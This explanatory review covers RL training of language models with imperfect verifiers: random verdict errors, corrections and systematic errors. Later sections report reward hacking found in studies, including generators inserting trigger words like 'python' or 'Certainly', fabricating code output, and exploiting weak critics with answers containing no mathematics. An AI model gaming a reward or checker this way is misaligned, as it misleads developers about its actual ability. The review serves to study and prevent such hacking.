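When correct answers are too rare to guide learning, partial credit can help training get started. *T1* (2026) trains an agent on command-line tasks that were initially too hard for it to complete. The reward depends on how many of a task's automatic checks the agent passes, rather than only on full success. These checks examine the result and don't rely on a language model's judgment of each step, so they avoid many of a learned critic's errors. This approach requires tasks with enough separate checks, which an older collection, TMax-15k, lacked.

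A learned critic can also sometimes find useful differences between failures. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes an agent that failed a household task eight times. The critic gave high scores to opening the fridge and the microwave and picking up the potato, and near-zero scores to attempts that did nothing. Across all the failed groups in the first round of training, steps that explored a new place or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top-scoring tenth. In two example tasks, the trained agent finished in nine steps, while agents trained by two other methods used all 50 without finishing.

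The evidence in mathematics is more mixed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained models on 1,758 problems that the original model mostly failed. Combining the answer key with step credit for failed attempts gave the best accuracy, 52.1%, on the hardest level of MATH-500, but that level has only 134 problems, so small differences mean little. Step rewards without the answer key did worse than the answer key alone, although the two had performed equally well on the full set of training problems.

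Step credit based on rollouts doesn't help when no completion succeeds, because the estimated chance of success is then zero both before and after each step, so no step appears to make progress. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested having a different model write the completions. The two helper models produced nonzero step credits about 50% and 60% of the time, but the generators still failed to learn the task.

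Step verdicts can also help without becoming rewards. *ProCeedRL* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to catch poor actions while an agent is still working on a training task. The system goes back, replaces the action with an improved one and lets the agent continue, but the reward still depends only on the final outcome. On MuSiQue, a test of questions that require several searches, accuracy was 29.5%, compared with 23.6% for a standard method with a similar amount of computation. A false rejection in this system leads to an unnecessary replacement instead of directly lowering the reward, but accuracy fell to 19.1% when the system went back more often.

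## Random verdict errors in training

Whichever rule developers use to combine step verdicts, some of the resulting rewards will be wrong. Random errors are the simplest to analyse. Their probability depends only on whether the answer is right, so a generator can't learn to trigger them by writing in a particular way. In theory, J largely determines how much these errors weaken the training signal, but J alone doesn't explain the accuracy losses in experiments, which have ranged from almost nothing to 30 percentage points.

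### How wrong verdicts weaken the signal

Let r be an answer's true reward, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The critic approves a right answer with probability 1 − a and a wrong one with probability b, so the expected reward is

b + Jr

A wrong answer earns b on average, and a right one earns b + J, which equals 1 − a. If a share p of the answers is right, the average reward in a large group is b + Jp. GRPO subtracts this average, which cancels b and leaves

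J(r − p)

With a faultless critic, the difference between right and wrong answers would be r − p. Random errors therefore multiply this difference by J, so the hypothetical critic of whole solutions, with J = 0.5, halves it.

GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation. The critic approves a share q = b + Jp of the answers, and rewards of 0 and 1 with that average have a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). The gap between the average advantage of right answers and that of wrong ones is therefore

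J / √(q(1 − q))

| Share of answers that are right | Gap with a faultless critic | Gap with a = 20%, b = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.15 |
| 99% | 10.05 | 1.24 |

The loss is smallest when half the answers are right. When nearly all are right, a perfect critic gives the rare mistake a very large negative advantage. The hypothetical critic also rejects many right answers, so the mistake's advantage is much less negative.

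In a group of eight answers of which only one is right, the critic approves on average 0.8 right answers and 2.1 wrong ones, so most of the answers it approves are wrong. Training still favours the right answer on average, because the critic approves it more often than any single wrong one. Averaged over all possible verdicts, the right answer's advantage is 0.98, compared with 2.65 under a perfect critic. But in 18% of such groups, the critic rejects the right answer and approves at least one wrong one, and the update then favours the approved wrong answers over the right one.

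The same formula applies to a step critic once its verdicts are combined into a single reward. Under the minimum rule, the hypothetical step critic has a J of only 0.25 on 20-step solutions, and the gap is 0.59 when half the answers are right.

### Slower learning, no learning and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict the course of training. They treat each problem as a repeated choice among a few ways of answering, and GRPO makes the ways that score above average more common. In the simplest version, with one right way and one wrong way, the share p of right answers changes at the speed

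η × J / √(q(1 − q)) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average, and p changes only by chance. If J is negative, p falls towards 0. The speed is also zero when p is 0, so even a faultless critic can't teach a generator to solve a problem that it never gets right.

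In this model, random errors with a positive J slow learning down but don't change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. For the hypothetical critic, that estimate is accurate only when about half the answers are right. Progress is about three times slower when 10% or 90% are right, and eight times slower when 99% are.

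False rejections cause the slow finish. With a faultless critic, the remaining errors eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time, so reaching 0.1% takes about three times as long as reaching 1%. If the critic makes any false rejections, the remaining errors eventually shrink in proportion to 1/t, and reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as long.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs for 10,239 problems, sampling eight programs per problem. They ran tests to judge each program, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts, each independently of the others. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after two passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

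| False rejections (a) | False approvals (b) | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The gains also shrink roughly as J does. With J = 0.7, the model kept almost three quarters of the gain from a faultless critic. But with J = −0.1, the model lost nearly all of its ability, far faster than the theory predicts for so weak a signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that the worsening model may have written longer answers that ran over the length limit. Training gives such answers zero even if the reasoning was correct up to that point, which lowers J further.

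The experiment ended after 1,410 updates, so it can't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have reached 20.8%. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether noisy runs catch up in two smaller Qwen2.5 models trained with GRPO on GSM8K. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation, but the extra computation went into more answers per problem. In the formula, more answers make the average update more reliable but don't enlarge the advantage gap, so this result doesn't rule out that longer training would help.

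### Similar errors, very different losses

In other experiments, generators tolerated much more error than this. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with PPO. They reversed the reward of every answer to a randomly chosen 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, which gives a J of zero.

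Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short programming problems from MBPP and scored programs by the share of tests they passed. Reversing the results for whole groups 20% of the time lowered scores by less than one point late in training, and reversing them 30% of the time lowered scores by about two. At 40% the loss was substantial. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the uncertainty is larger than the losses at 20% and 30%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In a preliminary check on graduate-level science questions, 30% reversals did no visible harm, but each setting was run only once.

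El Mansouri and colleagues reported much larger losses. They flipped verdicts separately for each answer and trained five small models with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table lists some of their results with the others. The figures for Lv and colleagues, and for per-answer flips on MBPP, compare the best scores during training. The rest compare scores late in training or at its end.

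| Study | Generator and test | Verdicts flipped | J | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Per answer | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Per question | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | Per question | 0.6 | Under 1 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MBPP | Per answer | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | Per answer | 0.3 | 0.2 |
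| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH | Per answer | 0.3 | 27.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Per answer | 0.1 | 30.7 |

Losses in points are hard to compare because the models had different amounts to gain. The Python model lost 2.2 points, which was 28% of the improvement available from a faultless critic. Qwen2.5-7B lost 3.8 points of a 71-point improvement, or about 5%. A model that starts at 5% on MATH-500 and ends above 70% probably had much of the ability before training. Even a weak training signal might be enough to bring that ability out.

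The effect of errors also depends on whether they fall on whole questions or on single answers. Reversing every reward in a question's group of answers turns each advantage into its negative. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times the correct one. A group whose answers are all right still has equal rewards after the reversal, so its advantages stay at zero and the reversal does no harm.

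Flipping rewards for individual answers can give equally correct answers different rewards. In a group of eight right answers, a 10% flip rate gives a 57% chance that the critic rejects at least one. If it rejects exactly one, that answer's advantage is −2.65, and training makes the generator less likely to produce it. As the generator improves, it produces more groups in which every answer is right. This may be why Plesner and colleagues saw the best score fall from 0.900 to 0.864 when they flipped the results of 10% of individual programs, but only to 0.891 when they flipped 10% of whole groups. A second model, GLM4-9B, showed the same pattern. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, but they are evidence against Lv and colleagues' argument that errors on individual answers have minimal effect on final performance.

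Training settings explain another part of the disagreement. Many developers add a KL penalty, which penalizes the generator for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both show that the generator then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and that a lower J lowers that point. For a problem that the generator initially solves 30% of the time, a penalty weight of 0.5 limits its success rate to 79% with the hypothetical whole-solution critic and nearly 100% with a faultless one. The "rate, not fate" result therefore holds only without the penalty.

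Gupta and Joshi attribute the large losses in the El Mansouri experiments to a fixed training length, the KL penalty and the absence of clipping. Clipping is a standard technique that caps how far one update can change the probability of an answer. The penalty was probably not the main cause, because at its weight of 0.01 the formula gives a limit close to 100% for every error rate they tested. In a shorter test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring the usual clipping raised accuracy under wrong verdicts by about six points, although very tight clipping lowered it.

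The remaining differences depend on the model, in ways that nobody has explained well. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated errors poorly, and they argue that a model must already reason well to tolerate them. But with the same error rates on MATH, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Each of those results comes from a single run, so chance could account for part of the difference.

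### Which error costs more

Rad and colleagues trained with two critics, each with a J of 0.3. Accuracy was 16.0% after training with the critic that made only false rejections and 14.6% with the one that made only false approvals. They concluded that false approvals are more damaging.

The formula suggests that this depends on how often the generator is right. At equal J, the gap is larger when the critic's verdicts are split less evenly between approval and rejection, because their standard deviation is smaller. Near this model's starting accuracy of 13%, a critic whose only errors are rejecting 70% of right answers approves about 4% of all answers, and the gap is 1.55. A critic whose only errors are approving 70% of wrong answers approves 74% of all answers, and the gap is 0.68. In groups of eight, the difference is much smaller, because the first critic approves nothing in almost three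 quarters of the groups, and those groups have no effect on training.

Once more than half the answers are right, false rejections become more harmful than false approvals. Rad and colleagues also link their experimental result to the theory of late training, but that part of the theory predicts the opposite, because it is false rejections that slow the final stage. For random errors, false approvals are therefore the greater problem on hard tasks, and false rejections on tasks that the generator has nearly mastered. If training uses Dr.GRPO, which omits the division, only J affects the average update.

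Experiments that flip whole groups can't separate the effects of the two error rates, a and b. In another design, Plesner and colleagues decided separately for each group whether to reverse the results for all right answers and whether to reverse them for all wrong answers. With the hypothetical critic's rates, 56% of groups keep the correct advantages, 6% get the exact negatives of those advantages, and 38% have equal rewards and so no advantages. Swapping a and b would give the same percentages.

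With real reward models, a higher J did not lead to better generators. AceMath-7B-RM has a higher measured J than Llama3.1-8B-ORM (0.59 against 0.46) and far fewer false approvals, but El Mansouri and colleagues found that training with it produced worse generators in all three comparisons on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, reached 52.5% with AceMath-7B-RM and 64.0% with Llama3.1-8B-ORM. The measured error rates may not hold for the generators' own mistakes, and the errors of real models may not be random.

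### Correcting the update

A developer who knows both error rates can compensate for them. The backward correction replaces the critic's reward of 0 or 1 with

(reward − b) / J

For the hypothetical critic, the reward becomes 1.4 for an approval and −0.6 for a rejection. A right answer then earns 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as with a faultless critic. Each verdict is still as unreliable as before, but it now has a larger effect on the reward. With a = 50% and b = 40%, J is 0.1, and the reward is 6 for an approval and −4 for a rejection. One wrong verdict then changes the reward by ten points, which can make training unstable.

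This correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replaced the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation under an error-free critic. In Dr.GRPO, which has no divisor, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as a larger learning rate and a weaker penalty would. Comparing the correction with those two simpler changes would show how much it adds.

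El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems to estimate the error rates. Even with about 1,500 solutions, their estimate of J could be off by up to roughly a fifth under their bound. With artificial errors, the correction raised accuracy in all 16 main Dr.GRPO comparisons and in 11 of 12 comparisons in the shorter test of clipping. With real reward models, it added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K and between 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems.

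One of their checks suggests that the smaller gains may be due to chance. They tested the corrected rewards in GRPO with the ordinary divisor, which should have had no effect according to their own algebra. Accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The 3.7-point drop more likely reflects variation between identical runs, though they interpret it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. It is larger than all but two of the eight gains they report with real reward models.

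*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops a backward correction and a forward one. The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate. It changes the weight of each answer's update so that the average update has the right direction, even if its size is unknown. If a is the false rejection rate, weights of a for approved answers and −(1 − a) for rejected ones would do this. For the hypothetical critic, these are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer's average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and a wrong answer's is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.5. Training then makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right ones more likely. A different false approval rate would change only the wrong answer's average weight.

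The false rejection rate is also easier to estimate during training. A small language model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based program rejected, and the share it overturns is the estimate. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction converged faster than the backward one and stayed stable with more errors. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false rejections depended on the format of the answer. With real checkers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

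Neither correction works when the error rates differ from problem to problem and the developer knows only the average. If the answer key for one problem is wrong, the critic rejects right answers to that problem every time and may always approve a particular wrong one. J is then negative for that problem, even if the average is high. Repeating the training doesn't average out this error. Errors did average out in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues, because they drew new random errors each time a problem came up.

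The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes research on such faulty answer keys. In an earlier study, training on supposedly "100% incorrect" answers reduced performance by only 5%, but many of those answers were in fact right. When the answers were properly checked to be wrong, accuracy fell by over 9%, and current algorithmic remedies didn't prevent the loss. Gupta and Joshi report that, in this research, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Rechecking the answer key was the only remedy that worked.

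### A second look at rejected answers

Developers can also reduce the number of errors. TinyV, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that rechecks only the answers a rule-based program has rejected. Rule-based programs rarely approve wrong answers to mathematics problems, so approvals need no second check. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV raised the generator's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. Another system that combined a program with a language model added 2.3 points but lengthened training by about a quarter.

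Rechecking rejections can only turn them into approvals, so it lowers false rejections and raises false approvals. The program that made 10.4% false rejections and no false approvals on MATH-500 has a J of 0.90. If the hypothetical whole-solution critic rechecked the program's rejections, and its errors were unrelated to the program's, false rejections would fall to 2.1%, false approvals would rise to 30%, and J would fall to 0.68. A second checker that approves 80% of right answers would raise J only if it approved fewer than about 8% of wrong ones.

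The benefit is greater when the program rejects more right answers. If it rejects half of them, as such programs do on some science questions, the same critic would raise J from 0.50 to 0.60. Xu and colleagues didn't report TinyV's false approval rate, so its J is unknown. The accuracy gains suggest that it approved few wrong answers in their tests.

### Gains from random rewards

If J is zero, the generator should learn nothing from training. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

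Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which usually limits how far an update can raise a word's probability to about 20% of its current value. A word that the model already chooses 90% of the time can't reach that limit, because its probability can't exceed 100%, but a word with a probability of 2% reaches it at 2.4%. Updates can therefore favour what the model already tends to do, even if the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, which helps it on these problems, so reinforcing that habit would raise its accuracy without any information about which answers are right.

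*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On new problems that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards led to stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped the model recall answers.

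Chen and colleagues dispute the role of clipping in a 2026 paper. They calculate that its bias is too small to explain the gains, which they also found in models outside the Qwen family. They point instead to the strength of the original model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

The effect isn't general even among Qwen models. Random verdicts raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by only 0.6 points in the Python experiment, and Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn when Lv and colleagues reversed half of its rewards. But Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward that depended only on its use of 40 phrases such as "First I need to". Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards, before its solutions grew too long to finish. The small loss from reversing the verdicts on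 40% of questions is therefore weak evidence that the generator learned from the verdicts, since it could score almost as high without them.

A control run with random rewards would show how much of the improvement from training depends on the rewards being correct. By this comparison, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained depended on correct rewards.

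## Systematic errors that training amplifies

A random error rate stays the same however the generator changes, but a systematic one can rise because the generator can learn to produce the feature that triggers the error. The hypothetical critic of whole solutions approves 30% of wrong ones. If it picks them at random, it will still approve 30% at the end of training. But if it approves every wrong solution that closes with a line such as "This confirms the result", and 30% of them do at first, training can make the line more common and push the rate towards 100%. A test before training would show the same error rates, and the same J, in both cases.

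### How a feature spreads

Suppose a critic's only fault is that it approves every answer containing a certain phrase. The phrase starts in 1% of answers, and the generator is right 30% of the time whether or not it uses the phrase. At first the critic approves 1% of wrong answers, and J is 0.99. But answers with the phrase always get a reward of 1, while answers without it average 0.3, so GRPO reinforces the phrase. This effect is strongest on problems the generator can't solve. If seven of eight answers fail and the eighth passes because of the phrase, its advantage is 2.65, the highest possible in a group of that size.

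Growth is slow at first because so few answers contain the phrase. The formula that Rad and colleagues used for the spread of right answers also describes this case. If x is the share of answers with the phrase, x grows at a speed proportional to

(reward gap / standard deviation) × x²(1 − x)²

where the reward gap is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Going from 1% to 2% takes nearly half the time that the phrase needs to reach 50%. Going from 1% to 10% takes about four times as long as going from 10% to 90%.

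| Answers with the phrase | Wrong answers approved (b) | J | Average reward from the critic | Advantage gap between right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.31 | 2.15 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1.86 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The true reward is 0.30 in every row. By the last row, the critic approves all eight answers in more than 90% of groups, so those groups have no effect on training. A correct answer also receives almost no more reward than a wrong one.

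In practice the generator also becomes more accurate, so the phrase adds less to the average reward, only 0.1 at 90% accuracy. Whether the generator comes to use the phrase routinely therefore depends partly on how fast it learns to solve the problems.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors using sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums perfectly, so the team could add known kinds of error to the program's verdicts and still track the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four answers to each of 64 new sums.

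The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new sums after training. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that display formulas on their own line | 85.2% | 93.0% |
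| Rejects right answers that don't | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Approves any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the damaged runs into three patterns. In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a run with a faultless checker but ends near it. In a plateau, the true reward stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls. Random errors and systematic false rejections caused delays, although OLMo's 80.0% fits that label only loosely. Systematic false approvals caused plateaus or collapse.

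When the checker accepted near misses, it approved almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left the generator little to learn from. The two trigger words followed the same rule, but the generator developed different habits with each. It put "Certainly" at the start of its answers and did mostly sound arithmetic, whereas with "python" it wrote code it couldn't run and invented the output.

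The plateaus may reflect less learning than the table suggests. The untrained Qwen model already got 53.3% right when sampled with less randomness. Much of the rise to 64.3% may therefore come only from the trained model answering more consistently.

### Which features take over

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between the two words using a feature's conditional advantage, C, which is the average advantage, under a faultless judge, of the answers that contain the feature. In the group of four cosine answers with one right, the right answer had an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. A phrase that appeared in the right answer and one wrong answer would have C = 0.58, while a phrase that appeared only in wrong answers would have C = −0.58.

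The team then ran about 60 shorter trainings of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of answers at the start. These four show the general pattern:

| Phrase that earns approval | Share of answers at the start | C | True reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
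| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive C led to plateaus even when they were fairly rare, because learning to add correctly also made them more common. For phrases with a negative C, the outcome depended mostly on how common the phrase was at the start. "Let me verify" didn't spread, and the generator learned to add almost as well as with a faultless checker. "Reason step by" started out about twice as common and spread until the generator only repeated its instructions.

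No starting share is safe for every feature. Egashira and colleagues stress that collapse is possible even when the false approval rate is very low at first. But an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the same faulty checker did not harm it.

How often the error is rewarded also matters. When "python" earned approval only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the generator didn't exploit the word at all. This makes sense because a habit that ruins the answer but wins approval half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, and ordinary work earns more than that once over half of it is right.

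An experiment on open-ended tasks also found that features associated with good work spread sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with a language-model critic and added a bonus of 0.5 to any answer with a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. Qwen3-4B began to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. The earliest start, at step 68, was for a feature about equally common in good and bad answers. The latest, at step 478, was for one whose odds of appearing were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones. Six runs is a small sample, but the features were exploited in the same order when the team changed the size of the bonus.

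Their results also show a limit of the simple growth formula, which assumes that the generator can always produce the feature. One feature was a strict format that the model produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly. The share of outputs in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, regardless of the bonus.

### The case against J

Egashira and colleagues argue that error rates measured at the start, including J, can't predict these outcomes. Their clearest example is a checker that approves near misses on only one side of the correct answer, such as numbers slightly too high. It accepts half the range of wrong answers that a two-sided checker does, so it starts with fewer false approvals and a higher J. Yet training went worse with it, especially for OLMo. A range centred on the correct answer still rewards the generator for aiming at that answer, whereas a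 one-sided range probably teaches it to aim too high or too low.

A checker that rejected every answer in English had a J close to zero at the start, because it rejected nearly all right answers. But it only delayed both runs. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned to add, and OLMo found a way around the language detector. Ranking by J would have put this checker far below the "python" one, even though the "python" checker destroyed both generators.

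Measuring J throughout training would help, because J falls as a trigger spreads, but it couldn't distinguish a plateau from a collapse. Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, the checker approves nearly everything, and J is close to zero whether the trigger is "Certainly" or "python". Measuring error rates separately for answers with and without the trigger would expose the fault, but the developer would have to suspect that trigger already.

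Error rates are still useful. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which critics that were at most 81% accurate left the generator worse than it started, while critics that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Error rates are also more informative when a feature is hard to control. When Egashira and colleagues' checker approved wrong answers of a certain length, its false approval rate mostly stayed below 30%, and training was usually only delayed.

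The main results held with other random seeds, with two other training methods and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But they come from one arithmetic task with artificial triggers, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

### Occasional use of a faultless judge

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the faultless checker on only some training steps. Using it on one training step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With the "python" trigger, that rate slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing the collapse required using the faultless checker on every second step.

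In most of these runs, the trigger still spread to nearly every answer because the generator learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then approved everything, so the steps it scored had almost no effect on training, and nearly all the learning came from the steps with faultless checks. A developer who saw accuracy recover might wrongly conclude that the fault had gone. If the faultless checks stopped, training would no longer favor correct work.

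### What happens with real critics

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a critic can improve on a fixed test and become worse for training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using a program that compared final answers and a small language model that rechecked the program's rejections. Fine-tuning the small model as a critic raised the share of right answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its approvals that were correct from 68% to 73%.

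The generator's best average score on six tests was 57.3% with the original small model as critic, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one and 55.0% with the program alone. After about 450 training iterations, the fine-tuned critic's reward rose sharply. The reward according to GPT-4o later fell steeply, and training collapsed. The generator had learned to submit answers that contained no mathematics but still won the critic's approval.

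Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. With xVerify-3B, another fine-tuned critic, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. xVerify-3B gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, which Huang and colleagues think makes it harder to exploit.

Critics that use rubrics show a more gradual version of the problem. A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the critic marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the critic had newly marked as met. They counted a new mark as wrong only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

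| Critic | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% wrong | Rose from 63% to 75% wrong |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These percentages can rise even if the generator isn't exploiting the critic more. As real improvements run out, fewer of the new credits are deserved, so mistaken credits make up a larger share even if they occur at a constant rate. But a constant rate wouldn't explain why the weak critic's reward kept climbing after the reward from the three judges had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the generator trained with the weak critic peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong critic improved to the end.

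The critics wrongly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred claims that weren't in it, or when it was merely on the right topic. The proportions of these mistakes hardly changed during training and were similar for both critics, although the weak critic made about seven times as many as the other. The generator seems to have produced more of the kinds of answer that critics already tended to overrate.

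A better critic doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. On medical questions, three judges using the rubrics preferred a model trained with a strong critic to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. Criteria that rewarded including something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, and the trained model's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate.

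Wording can similarly distort PRM scores. For example, a generator described in Gupta and Joshi's survey lost 43% of its reward gain to rephrasing.

Some systematic false approvals don't spread during training. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of incomplete tests for short Python programs. The tests raised the training reward by about eight points without changing accuracy on new problems, and the amount of wrong code they approved didn't grow over 800 training steps. This may be because the generator can't reuse a gap in one problem's tests on the next problem, as it can a phrase that wins approval on any problem.

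### Valid methods that disappear

When a critic systematically rejects correct answers that share a feature, training teaches the generator to avoid that feature. Suppose the generator gives four correct answers to the cosine problem. One uses the short method that starts from 568 = 720 − 152, which the critic always rejects, and the critic accepts the other three. The rejected answer gets an advantage of −1.73, so training makes the method rarer. Once the generator stops using the method, the critic's measured false rejection rate falls to zero, even though the critic would still reject it. A developer who measured the rate only at the end of training would miss this error.

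Accuracy barely falls if other methods work equally well. In the arithmetic experiments, Qwen lost less than a point whichever format the checker rejected. OLMo lost nine points when it had to adopt displayed formulas, so the loss from switching can vary between models. The harm could be greater in mathematics, where some problems may be solvable only by the method that the generator no longer uses. Egashira and colleagues also note that a checker that rejects every answer in some subject gives the generator nothing to learn from in that subject.

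Answer-matching programs may reject more correct answers as the generator improves. Huang and colleagues found that these programs recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, because hard problems often have answers that can take many forms. On the most difficult of their four problem sets, the share fell to 78%. They compared different models, not one model at different stages of training. If the pattern also holds within a training run, the generator gets the least credit for the problems it has only just learned to solve.

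### Answer keys that repeat the generator's mistakes

Errors in the answer key are also systematic, and they are especially harmful if the key contains a mistake the generator already tends to make. If the key for the cosine problem wrongly lists 28, then of the four answers used earlier, the two that gave 28 get an advantage of +1, while the correct answer, 152, gets −1, as does 62.

Zhu and Kang (2026) built a whole training set like this for *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the research on faulty answer keys that Bridgewater described. They used wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the keys for all 12,769 problems, then trained the same model on them. Compared with training on correct keys, this lowered accuracy by about nine points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another set of competition problems.

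During training, the generator earned about two and a half times as much reward from wrong answer keys as from correct ones, because it was already inclined to give those wrong answers. Its choice of words also became less varied, so it was less likely to find a correct approach by chance. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". The trained model did slightly better than the original with one attempt at a problem but worse with several, so it could solve fewer problems overall.

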